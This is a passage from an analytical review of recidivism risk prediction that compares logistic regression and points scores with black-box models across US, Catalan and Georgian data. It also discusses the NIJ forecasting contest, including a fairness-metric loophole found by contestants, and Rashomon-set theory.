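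Machine learning did better than the LS/CMI in the middle of the scale, where it is hardest to tell who will reoffend. Among people with the same LS/CMI total, machine learning had an AUC of nearly 0.60, while the LS/CMI had 0.50. The LS/CMI could only have 0.50 in this comparison, because people with the same total are tied and AUC counts ties as half. A model that uses the individual items can rank these people, and so can a logistic regression on the 43 items, so the improvement need not come from complexity.

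A study of the same tool in Quebec gives a clearer account of what goes wrong with unweighted sums. Arbour, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores*, fitted a random forest to all 45,535 LS/CMI assessments made there between 2008 and 2015 and compared its probabilities with the tool's risk categories. The categories overestimated the risk of older people by about 10 percentage points. Arbour and colleagues name three causes:

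- the items do not all matter equally
- the score leaves out or oversimplifies some of what assessors record
- the score ignores age

An analyst could fix all three problems with a regression that gives each item its own weight, uses the full answers and includes age. The Quebec study strongly supports replacing the old scoring rule, but it is not evidence that the replacement has to be a random forest. Replacing the rule matters for older prisoners whichever model is chosen.

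Wang and colleagues tested existing tools, refitted regressions and black boxes on the same people, so the two kinds of gain can be measured separately.

| Place and outcome | Existing tool | Refitted regression | Best black box | Refitting gain | Complexity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, any conviction, 2 years | 0.711 (PSA) | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Kentucky, violent conviction, 2 years | 0.743 (PSA) | 0.769 | 0.784 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
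| Kentucky, any conviction, 6 months | 0.718 (PSA) | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Broward, any charge, 2 years | 0.631 (COMPAS) | 0.670 | 0.658 | 0.039 | −0.012 |

In Kentucky, about two-thirds of the improvement over the PSA came from refitting. In Broward, all of the improvement over COMPAS came from refitting, and the black box improved on COMPAS by less than the refitted regression did. These refitting gains include the benefit of extra inputs, since the Kentucky regression used more than 30 and the PSA uses seven for new arrests. The comparison also puts both tools at a disadvantage, because the PSA's developers designed it for the period before trial, not for fixed windows of six months or two years, and Northpointe appears to have developed these COMPAS scores for people on parole.

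Like the three CORELS rules, two other very short models matched COMPAS in Broward. RiskSLIM gave one point each for being 31 or younger, having four or more prior misdemeanor charges and having any charge in the past three years. Its AUC was 0.624, within the margin of error of COMPAS's 0.631. Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, classified Broward defendants about as accurately as COMPAS did. These results reflect badly on a commercial tool that draws on up to 137 variables, but in Broward the refitted regression and the random forest both did better than the RiskSLIM score.

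Where a model was fitted also mattered more than what kind of model it was. Wang and colleagues tested models on Kentucky defendants, using only the inputs recorded in both Kentucky and Broward County, Florida. A regression had an AUC of 0.739 when fitted in Kentucky and 0.664 when fitted in Broward. For XGBoost, the figures were 0.757 and 0.689. Using a model from Broward therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.07, while choosing regression over XGBoost lowered it by 0.018 when both were fitted in Kentucky. The small Broward sample may explain part of the loss, but a regression fitted to the much larger Kentucky sample still scored 0.054 lower in Broward than one fitted there. Some of that gap may come from the different outcomes, since Kentucky counted convictions and Broward counted charges.

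### The proposal to replace RisCanvi

Catalonia faces this choice with its prison risk tool, RisCanvi. In 2024, auditors from the company Dribia proposed replacing the tool's logistic regression with CatBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees. Singh and Castillo tested that proposal by adding the alternative it had left out, a points score fitted to the same new data.

Singh and Castillo first had to find out who had reoffended. RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison within five years for a new crime. Courts are slow, so some people leave prison and then go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which doesn't count as reoffending. Officials had identified reoffenders by hand, irregularly and with some mistakes. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into an algorithm, and researchers at the Department of Justice checked samples of its labels and explained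 the errors until none were left. The algorithm then reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015.

This gave them 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as the data behind the current RisCanvi. They fitted CatBoost and SLIM to releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison for a new crime. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. A model that predicted nobody would reoffend would score 50%.

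| Model | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as deployed | 84.3% | 5.2% | 71.5% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 12.1% | 46.6% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| SLIM | 17.0% | 43.0% | 64.6% | 70.0% |

RisCanvi, the deployed regression, missed about 460 of the roughly 545 reoffenders. Its accuracy was 71.5%, barely above the 71% that would come from predicting that no one would reoffend. CatBoost missed about 65 reoffenders, but it flagged more than 600 people who did not return to prison, compared with about 70 for RisCanvi.

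CatBoost's balanced accuracy was 15.4 percentage points higher than RisCanvi's, but SLIM, a weighted sum with whole-number weights, achieved 14.7 points of that gain. CatBoost's extra complexity added 0.7 of a point, about as much as SLIM's results varied between runs. If Catalonia compared RisCanvi only with CatBoost, it might wrongly conclude that regression had failed.

RisCanvi's poor result probably has several causes. Its developers had far fewer cases to learn from, and its labels were out of date. The threshold also matters a great deal, because a model that flags only 5% of the people who stay out of prison will miss many reoffenders, however well it ranks people. In the invented example of 1,000 people from the first section, the same score has a balanced accuracy of 64% with a threshold of 50% and 68% with one of 30%. RisCanvi might have looked better if it had flagged as many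 people as SLIM and CatBoost did. Singh and Castillo don't report AUCs, which would have shown how well each model ranks people regardless of its threshold.

They also didn't refit a logistic regression to the new data, so the study doesn't show exactly how much of the improvement Catalonia could get by keeping its present type of model. Catalonia could probably get most of it, because a SLIM score is a weighted sum like a regression's, with the extra restriction that its weights are whole numbers.

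### Seventy-eight scores that mostly agree

Singh and Castillo then collected 78 points scores whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of that of the best score they had found, and whose error rates differed little between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The full set of models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one is called a Rashomon set.

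The weights in these 78 scores varied widely, but their predictions varied less. Two scores picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most of the differences were for people close to the threshold. These differences matter because the 78 formulas were equally good, so where their predictions differ, a prisoner's rating depends on which one the prison adopts.

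This agreement was not inevitable. Suppose a large set of scores are each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly SLIM's error rate on the 2019 releases. In the worst case their mistakes are spread evenly, so that 35% of the scores are wrong about each person. Two randomly chosen scores then disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability

2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46

so they agree only about 54% of the time. Singh and Castillo prove an exact version of this limit for any number of models. The actual scores agreed far more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

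For the 30% of people on whom the scores differed, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 ratings, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. On the 2019 releases, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 70.6%, practically the same as CatBoost's. It wrongly flagged 27.8% instead of 46.6% of the people who stayed out of prison, but missed 31.1% instead of 12.1% of reoffenders. Each rating still comes from one readable formula, although a prisoner would have to compare all 78 ratings to check that theirs was the lowest.

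The rule's success partly reflects how Singh and Castillo built the training data. For releases after 2014, they could include people who had already reoffended but not people who might still do so within five years, so more than half of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test group. Models fitted to such data are likely to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest of many ratings corrects for that. Singh and Castillo made no similar correction for CatBoost. With a higher threshold, it too would have flagged fewer people who did not reoffend and missed more who did.

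## What a forecasting contest and systematic reviews found

In most of these comparisons, the researchers who built the models also judged them. This can inflate the results even if everyone is honest. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true AUC of 0.70, and chance typically moves each measured AUC up or down by 0.01, independently of the others. The best version will score about 0.72, and the team will probably publish that one. Researchers may also spend much more time tuning the method they favour than the regression they compare it with.

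A contest with hidden outcomes guards against both problems. The organiser withholds the outcomes of the test group, so no team can pick the version of its model that happens to fit them, and every team has a reason to make its own method perform as well as possible. The National Institute of Justice ran such a contest in 2021.

### The Georgia parole contest

The Recidivism Forecasting Challenge used the Georgia parole records that Ingram and colleagues later analysed. Teams fitted their models to 18,028 people who left prison between 2013 and 2015. For the other 7,807, whom the organisers picked at random, teams saw the facts about each person but not whether they were later arrested. Teams had to submit the probability that each person would be arrested for a new crime in the first year. The organisers then removed everyone who had been arrested, and teams forecast the second year for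 the rest, and later the third.

The institute received 57 entries for the first year. It scored forecasts for men and women separately by Brier score, and gave prizes to teams of up to ten people and to larger teams.

The official analysis, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022), compared the winners with some very simple baselines. One gave everyone a 50% risk, which produces a Brier score of 0.25. The others gave each person the average arrest rate for people of the same race, gender or age, or some combination of these. The table shows the best of those baselines beside the winning scores that the National Institute of Justice published.

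| Group and year | Best demographic baseline | Best small team | Best large team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.190 |
| Men, year 2 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| Men, year 3 | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Women, year 1 | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Women, year 2 | 0.145 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| Women, year 3 | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.114 |

(The official analysis has a slip in its column for women in year 1, which actually holds the average of the men's and women's scores. Taking out the men's half gives the baseline of 0.170 shown here.)

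The winners' squared errors were about 10% to 18% lower than those of the best baselines. The baselines ignored criminal records, so a regression that used those records would probably have beaten them easily too. The comparison therefore can't show that more advanced algorithms have improved forecasting. White and colleagues suggest that they have, but also say that the winners' extra information may explain part of the improvement.

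### How far a regression fell short

Most of the prizes went to complex models. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 reports by winning teams. Seventeen teams used decision trees, mostly boosted ones, ten used neural networks and seven used some form of regression. These counts overlap because 17 of the 25 teams combined several models. But the National Institute of Justice also lists a winner's paper based on lasso regression with some newly constructed inputs.

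The official baselines did not include a regression, but two pairs of contestants tested one. Mohler and Porter (*A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, 2021) fitted models to 9,000 of the people whose outcomes were public and tested the models on the other 9,028. They used only nine inputs, including age, gang affiliation and total prior arrests. For arrests in the first year, linear regression, logistic regression and XGBoost all had Brier scores of 0.192 or 0.193, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

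Those scores cover men and women together. Combined in the same way, the best large team's first-year scores come to about 0.186 and the best demographic baseline's to about 0.205. An ordinary regression with nine inputs therefore closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the winner. The comparison is rough because the test groups were different, although both were random samples of the same parolees. Complexity also can't explain all of the remaining 0.007, since the winners had twice as many records to learn from and many more inputs.

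Nine inputs may be too few for XGBoost to reach its best accuracy. Giovanni Circo and Andrew Wheeler expanded the data to 135 columns, and their XGBoost model won the small-team prize for forecasts about men in the second year, with an AUC of about 0.74. They write in *National Institute of Justice Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2022) that a lasso regression did nearly as well on test data, though not well enough to place in the top five for accuracy. They don't give its score. The abstract of their journal article, *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (2025), likewise describes the performance of many different models as very similar.

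Wheeler (2022), in *New paper an open source replication of a winning recidivism prediction model*, suggests that machine learning needs very large datasets, and that even with around 20,000 records, regression still performs close to tree-based models. Wheeler, who won with a black box, guesses that a score with simple weights would miss the leaderboard but be good enough for an agency to use.

The second-year results are harder to dismiss, because the best score for men among the large teams was 0.154, well ahead of Circo and Wheeler's 0.166. White and colleagues say in their 2025 synthesis that winning scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place and that the differences do not matter in practice, which is true of some prizes but not this one.

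Part of the lead may come from a flaw in the data. From the second round, teams also received facts about each person's supervision, such as the share of days employed and the number of jobs per year. These were averages over all three years, so a forecast for year two could draw on what happened in year three. White and colleagues also warn that some inputs may have revealed the outcome because of how staff entered the data. The team IdleSpeculation, which came second for men that year, tried to split the averages into their parts and found the parts useful. One part was the length of time used to calculate jobs per year, which would be a clue to an arrest if the arrest ended someone's supervision early.

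A model that uses such hints can win prizes but is no use to a parole officer, who doesn't yet have the next year's job records. Ingram and colleagues used the same supervision facts when they found that XGBoost's AUC was 0.04 higher than the lasso's, so some of that gap may come from these hints. The first round is a fairer test because teams didn't have these facts. The nine winning scores for men in that round ranged only from 0.190 to 0.192.

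White and colleagues conclude that the simpler models did about as well as the complex ones, and advise agencies to consider simple models with transparent results. The advice is reasonable, but they studied only winners, so their sample would not include reports on any regressions that finished far down the list. White and colleagues also say they could not test whether models with fewer inputs would do as well.

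### A published score that was too good

The Georgia data also show what can go wrong without an outside judge. In 2023 Lee, O and Eck published a method called relaxed naive Bayes, presented as easier to interpret. For the first year they reported Brier scores of 0.104 for women and 0.159 for men, far better than the contest's winning scores of 0.154 and 0.190. They reported implausibly low scores for logistic regression and random forests too.

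Wheeler had reviewed the paper for two other journals and told its authors that the results were wrong. Wheeler rebuilt the model in about 50 lines of code and concluded that the authors had miscalculated the Brier scores. The corrected scores were close to everyone else's but not good enough for the leaderboard. If the published figures had been right, the method would have won more than $150,000 in the contest.

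Wheeler concludes that a short list of weights makes a score simple for the person who reads it, but an outside researcher who wants to verify its accuracy needs simple code that reproduces the result. Claims about how well an interpretable model predicts can be badly wrong, and the model's weights would not reveal the mistake.

### The fairness prize

The institute gave separate prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and fair to black and white parolees. It classed anyone with a forecast of 50% or more as a predicted reoffender. It then compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people with no new arrest whom the model had wrongly flagged, and scored each entry as

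(1 − Brier score) × (1 − difference between the black and white false positive rates)

The National Institute of Justice chose false positives because a wrong high-risk label can bring excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes.

Mohler and Porter noticed that a team could easily avoid the penalty by lowering every forecast above 50% to 49.99%. The model then flags nobody, so both false positive rates are zero. This barely reduces accuracy. Suppose one parolee in ten has a true risk of 60%. Lowering their forecasts from 60% to 49.99% raises their average squared error from 0.24 to about 0.25, which adds only 0.001 to the Brier score for the whole group. With a Brier score of 0.19, the penalty for a difference of two percentage points between the false positive rates would be about 0.016.

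The trick worked because a forecast of 50% was unusual when only 30% of parolees had a new arrest in the first year. In Mohler and Porter's tests, it did as well as or better than more sophisticated ways of balancing the error rates, and it worked for both linear regression and XGBoost. In the contest, their team capped its forecasts for women and came first, third and second in the three rounds of the fairness prize. For men, the team did not cap its forecasts and never reached the top five.

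Circo and Wheeler also capped their forecasts and won several fairness prizes. Wheeler (2021) says in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that the team's capped forecasts even won the second-round prize for overall accuracy among small teams.

Even the official baselines received no penalty, because none of them gave anyone a risk of 50% or more. One of them assigned risk using only race, gender and age, yet it counted as perfectly fair on this measure.

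Mohler and Porter point out that a score that flags nobody can't help an agency find the people who need more support. Lowering the threshold brings back the difficult choices. With a 50% threshold and no cap, Circo and Wheeler's model missed nearly 84% of the people arrested in the second year. At 35%, it missed 66% and wrongly flagged 13% of those who were not arrested. They suggest setting the threshold by how serious each kind of error is, or by how many people an agency can supervise closely.

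### What the reviews found

A contest covers only one state and one set of records. Reviews cover many more studies, but they inherit the weaknesses of those studies.

Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, searched two databases and selected 12 studies of reoffending. The average AUC was 0.74. Logistic regression performed best more often than any other method. Travaini and colleagues conclude that it did about as well as random forests and that complexity does not seem essential.

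The conclusion is consistent with the contest's results, but the review supports it only weakly. Travaini and colleagues took only the best model from each study, which favours lucky results, and averaged the results across different crimes, countries and age groups. They counted LogitBoost, a boosting method, as a variant of logistic regression. They rated nine of the 12 studies at low risk of bias, but used a checklist meant for judging reviews rather than individual studies.

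A more critical review, *Machine learning for violence prediction*, came out in July 2026. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues searched for studies up to September 2025 and found 38, which described 40 black-box models for predicting violence. They rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias. Only eight reported calibration, and only three did external validation, which means testing a model on data from another place or period. The reviewers do not recommend using any of the models.

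Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated only three studies as having a low risk of bias, and singled out the comparison of Kentucky and Florida by Wang and colleagues for following all the required procedures. Judging by the methods and the number of models, the other two appear to be the Dutch study by Tollenaar and van der Heijden and the 15-state study by Zeng and colleagues. In all three, regression predicted violence as well as the best black box or nearly as well.

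### Why published AUCs are often too high

The most common fault was having too few violent people for the number of inputs. Suppose a hospital has records of 26 violent patients and 300 others, with 67 yes-or-no facts about each patient, each as random as a coin toss. By chance, one of the 67 will probably separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.63. A model that combines several of these facts will look even better on these records, then fail on new patients. With 8,500 violent people and 100,000 others, the best of the 67 would have an AUC of only about 0.51.

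These numbers are close to real ones. One study in the review had 26 violent patients and 67 inputs, and reported an AUC of 0.91. The two-year model by Wang and colleagues had 8,526 violent reoffenders and 41 inputs, with an AUC of 0.78. The smaller study's higher AUC is much less trustworthy.

A common rule is to have at least ten people with the outcome for each input in a regression, and at least 20 for more complex methods, which can fit chance patterns more easily. Only six of the 40 models are known to have had more than 20 per input, and half had fewer than ten. Small samples are therefore likely to inflate the apparent accuracy of black boxes more than that of regressions.

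All 38 studies did check their models internally, usually by repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. This catches much of the problem, but not if the researchers have already used everyone's outcomes to choose the inputs. For eight of the models, researchers first chose inputs by testing each one separately against the outcome. In six studies, an input may have been part of the definition of the outcome, which is a more direct version of the leak in the Georgia data.

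External validation is a harder test. The three studies that did it covered four models, and all four did worse on the new data.

| Black box | Outcome | AUC on original data | AUC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Violent crime | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | Violent reoffending, 6 months | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Boosted trees | Violent reoffending, 2 years | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Support vector machine using written text | Violent behaviour | 0.98 | 0.91 |

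Inflated original figures explain only part of the drop. The two boosted-tree models came from Wang and colleagues, who moved them between states that recorded reoffending differently, and their regressions lost accuracy too. An agency that buys a model built elsewhere should still expect accuracy closer to the figures in the last column.

Kozhevnikova and colleagues advise researchers to keep black boxes for large and complex datasets and to use methods such as logistic regression for routine records. Their own count of faults can't support that advice, because their review excluded regression models. They rely instead on studies that compared the two approaches directly, including a 2019 review of medical prediction by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression. Seena Fazel, the senior author of the Kozhevnikova review, has a stake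 in the question because he is a developer of OxRec, which is based on regression. But the review also cites two earlier reviews of violence tools, both co-written by Fazel, that found mixed performance and poor methods whether the tools used regression or machine learning.

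## Why the accuracy gap is usually small and when it could grow

Logistic regression is usually almost as accurate as the best black box on criminal records, probably in large part because a typical risk score uses only a few facts, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that machine learning gains most on text, sound and video, where a huge number of measurements can combine in complicated ways. Richer data might therefore widen the gap, and researchers have begun to try some.

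### Patterns that a regression can miss without harm

A regression can miss a real pattern and still rank everyone correctly. Suppose a court sorts the people it released into four equal-sized groups, and an analyst fits a regression on age and criminal record.

| Group | True reoffending rate | Regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, long record | 70% | 66% |
| Young, short record | 40% | 44% |
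| Older, long record | 30% | 34% |
| Older, short record | 20% | 16% |

A long record multiplies the odds of reoffending by 3.5 for young people but only by 1.7 for older people. Without an interaction term between age and record, the regression applies a single multiplier of about 2.6 to everyone. Its estimates are off by about four percentage points in every group. Because it still ranks the groups correctly, it has the same AUC, 0.71, as a decision tree that has learned the true rates. The tree's Brier score is better by only 0.001.

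The AUC falls only if the regression ranks people in the wrong order, which could happen if a long record raised the risk for one age group and lowered it for another. Such reversals seem unlikely for age and criminal record, but are easier to imagine among facts about someone's daily life, which most risk scores leave out.

### A ceiling that no formula can raise

In this example, 0.71 is also the highest AUC any model could reach, because age and record don't distinguish the 70% of young people with long records who reoffend from the 30% who don't.

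More facts about each person would raise the highest possible AUC, but not to 1, because reoffending also depends on what happens after release, such as whether the person gets a new job (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*). Suppose people's true risks on the day of release range evenly from 0% to 100%. A model that predicted every one of those risks exactly would have an AUC of only 0.83, since some people with a 20% risk reoffend and some with an 80% risk do not. Real risks are probably bunched more closely, which would make the highest possible AUC lower still. If a regression is already close to that limit, a black box can be only slightly more accurate.

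Errors in recording who reoffended shrink the gap further. Suppose 40 people in every 100 reoffend and the police arrest half of them, chosen at random, and nobody else. Of the 80 people without an arrest, 20 have also reoffended. When the AUC compares someone who was arrested with someone who was not, a quarter of the comparisons are therefore between two reoffenders, and no model can do better than chance on those. The result is

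measured AUC = 0.5 + 0.75 × (AUC for actual reoffending − 0.5)

A black box with an AUC of 0.80 for actual reoffending would appear to have an AUC of 0.725, and a regression with 0.76 would appear to have 0.695, so the gap would shrink from 0.04 to 0.03.

Police do not arrest offenders at random, though, and Singh and Castillo warn that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. A flexible model might learn such differences in policing better than a regression does, and so look more accurate without forecasting crime any better.

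### The set of nearly best models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out the mathematics behind Rudin's claim that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. The name comes from a Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. For a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, the set is

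R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

where L(f) is a model's error on the data and θ is the margin that counts as "nearly". The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models in F that belong to the set.

The four groups in the example give 16 possible rules, since a court can flag or clear each group. The best rule flags only young people with long records and is wrong about 30% of people. Reversing the decision for a group with reoffending rate p adds an error of

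(group's share of all people) × |1 − 2p|

| Change to the best rule | Added error |
|---|---|
| Also flag young people with short records | 5 points |
| Also flag older people with long records | 10 points |
| Also flag older people with short records | 15 points |
| Clear young people with long records | 10 points |

With a margin of five percentage points, the Rashomon set contains two of the 16 rules: the best one and "flag everyone young", which is simpler because it needs only one fact. With a margin of one point, only the best rule is left, and it needs both facts. The theory therefore supports Rudin's argument only if the set is still large at a margin small enough for a court to accept.

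Real classes contain far more models. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models, 1% of them are good, and the simple models are scattered among them at random. The chance that 526 simple models are all bad is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the complex models were good, we would need 5,156 simple models to be equally sure that at least one was good.

Simple models are not really a random sample of complex ones, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call that example artificial. They prove another theorem on more natural assumptions:

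- a small change to a model's predictions makes only a small difference to its measured error
- every good complex model has a simple model close to it

Under these assumptions, the more the models in the Rashomon set can differ from one another, the more simple models the set must contain. But this result depends mostly on the second assumption. If every good complex model has a simple model close to it, it is hardly surprising that good simple models exist. Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

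One suggested indirect check is to run several standard methods and see whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the set of accurate models may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple one. This is good advice, but an agency has to run the comparison before it can rely on the theory. The theorem based on random sampling also has to allow for chance variation in the data. With 10,000 records and 99% confidence, the best simple model's error on those records could be 1.5 percentage points worse than the margin alone implies, which matters when the dispute is over differences of a point or two.

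In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when the Rashomon set is large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that the set seems to be large for most real tabular datasets, but that cases where it is tiny are easy to construct.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

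Random errors in the recorded outcomes make the set bigger. Suppose clerks record a quarter of the outcomes in the four-group example wrongly. Each group's recorded rate moves halfway towards 50%, which halves every added error in the table above. The five-point set now contains four rules instead of two. The new ones are "flag everyone with a long record", which is simple and fairly sensible, and "flag nobody". The set grew because the errors made good rules harder to tell from bad ones, so its size alone is not evidence that the models in it are good.

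Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a longer route from noise to simple models, which runs through the analyst's choices:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Models therefore do worse on new people than on the people used to fit them.
3. The analyst notices this when testing the models and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good, because the total number of possible trees grows faster with depth than the number of good ones.

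Semenova, Chen and colleagues found the fourth step in all 19 datasets they examined. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. The COMPAS data from Broward County were among the noisier datasets and had more good trees than the cleaner ones even before any outcomes were flipped. The researchers admit that the evidence linking noise to the size of the set of good models is mostly experimental. They also measured error by counting wrong yes-or-no predictions, so it is not clear how far their results extend to the kind of loss that analysts use to fit probabilities.

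The statistical reason to prefer a simple model also weakens as the number of records grows. In their formula, the main part of the gap between a model's accuracy on old and new data shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so 100 times as many records make it ten times smaller. An analyst can then use a more complex model with less risk of overfitting. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, in which boosted trees had a small advantage in Kentucky but none in the much smaller Broward sample. The two places differ in other ways too, but nothing in the theory suggests that a tie would last as datasets grow.

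### What written messages added

New data can improve a forecast whichever model uses them, so if a study adds text and a neural network at the same time, we can't tell which one helped. Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) come close to separating the two effects in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*. Their data included over 200,000 short messages from low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest, where residents praise or correct one another in writing as part of their treatment. Within three years, 22% of the 982 women and 25% of the 1,649 men were back in prison.

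A lasso regression using only facts recorded before entry predicted this with an AUC just above 0.5. Nath and colleagues then ran the messages through BERT, an early language model that converts text into 768 numbers, and added those numbers to the regression, which raised the AUC by 23% to 31%. Adapting BERT itself to the task did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.72. For messages that men received, the reported percentages imply an AUC of about 0.53 without text, 0.70 for the regression with text and 0.72 for the adapted model. Adding the text therefore raised the AUC by about 0.17, and using the more complex model raised it by about another 0.02.

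The regression got most of the benefit, but nobody could interpret it because its inputs, BERT's 768 numbers, have no individual meanings. A defendant would learn nothing from a coefficient on one of them. Nath and colleagues also had a language model rate the messages on four understandable themes: personal growth, community support, rule violations and disruptive conduct. For about 70% of the residents they checked, the model's leading theme matched the one human raters chose. A regression on those four ratings would be interpretable. But they used the ratings to study how residents influence one another, not to predict reoffending, so it is unclear how much accuracy such a regression would keep.

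The improvement also looks large because the starting point was poor. The facts recorded before entry included the total from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised but not the answers to its 54 questions. Ordinary records have done as well elsewhere as the messages did here. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a logistic regression using only age and number of prior crimes had an AUC of 0.72 for 1,000 defendants in Broward County. The messages may partly have made up for missing basic facts.

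Case notes are a more common kind of text. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study in which summaries of case notes made predictions of housing placements more accurate. Housing is a related but different field, so the study doesn't show how much probation officers' notes would improve criminal justice risk scores.

### Whole court cases and linked records

A risk score usually reduces a person's history to a few counts. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) instead gave the full sequence of hearings in 2,533 cases from one American city to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. At each step, the transformer forecast what would happen at the next hearing, choosing from 20 outcomes such as a guilty plea or a bond. It got 57% right, compared with 18% for random guesses based on how common each outcome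 was. An older kind of sequence network got 59%. These figures overstate the models' accuracy because the researchers told each model how many outcomes to name.

Clerks' notes contributed most to the transformer's score, which fell to 53% without them. In predicting the final outcome of a case, the transformer scored 57% when given the case history, and a simpler neural network given only the facts available at the start scored 49%. Because the two models used different data, the gap can't be attributed to the model alone. Rosen and Culotta did not test a regression, and their model predicts what courts do, not whether defendants reoffend. They say that nobody should use it to decide an individual's bail or sentence.

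Linking court files to records of employment, health or housing could give complex models a better chance of outperforming simple ones, because it adds inputs that might interact. An analyst can look for the important interactions among the 780 possible pairs of 40 inputs, but only a computer can search the almost 500,000 pairs of 1,000 inputs. Finding real patterns among so many pairs also takes data on many more people. By the rule of 20 reoffenders per input, 1,000 inputs would need 20,000 reoffenders. Larger datasets also help simple models, as the new points scores in Catalonia showed.

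### Language models and TabPFN

General-purpose language models could in principle bring outside knowledge to an ordinary criminal record. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, described 1,000 Broward defendants to GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. None did better than laypeople or COMPAS, although their average accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's. All three predicted too much reoffending. Attaching a photograph made them more accurate, even though the photographs did not show the defendants. Mallari and colleagues think the models respond differently when there is an image, whatever it shows. The models gave yes-or-no answers, so their accuracy can't be compared directly with the regression's AUC of 0.72 on the same defendants.

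*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model could improve a logistic regression's predictions of reoffending. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini pairs of defendants, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and turned its answers into a score. Adding this score to a logistic regression that already had the usual facts, along with predictions from a random forest, produced no significant improvement. The language model had relied mainly on criminal history, which happened not to predict reoffending in that sample.

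All of these models are now well behind the best available, and there appears to be no published test comparing the strongest models of late 2026 with a regression at predicting reoffending. The Broward records would be a poor choice for such a test because they have been public since 2016, so a new model may have been trained on the outcomes.

TabPFN is a more natural rival to regression because its developers built it for tables. It is a transformer trained in advance on artificial datasets. Given a new table with some outcomes known, it predicts the rest without further training. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper that explains the method to statisticians, quotes the developers' claim that it beats all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN sometimes outperforms the lasso even on data that fit the lasso's assumptions. A jurisdiction with few records might therefore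 gain from TabPFN even if its data contain no complicated patterns.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets. Default, like reoffending, depends on unforeseeable later events, so the result is a reason to try TabPFN on criminal records. There appears to be no published comparison of TabPFN with a regression on reoffending data.

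## What a small accuracy gap means for defendants and victims

When researchers fitted a black box and a logistic regression to the same records, the black box's AUC was at most about 0.04 higher, and sometimes it was lower. AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs of people, but a court decides about one person at a time. To judge whether a gap of 0.01 or 0.03 justifies an unreadable model, an agency needs to know how many more people the court would wrongly detain or release if it used the logistic regression instead.

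### Converting an AUC into people

Take 10,000 defendants, 3,000 of whom would reoffend if a court released everyone. The court detains the 2,000 with the highest scores. Suppose that the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders form two bell curves (normal distributions) with the same spread. The AUC then determines how far apart the two averages are, in standard deviations:

distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

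Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524, because 70% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.524 standard deviations above its average. An AUC of 0.70 therefore means the averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.71 means they are 0.78 apart.

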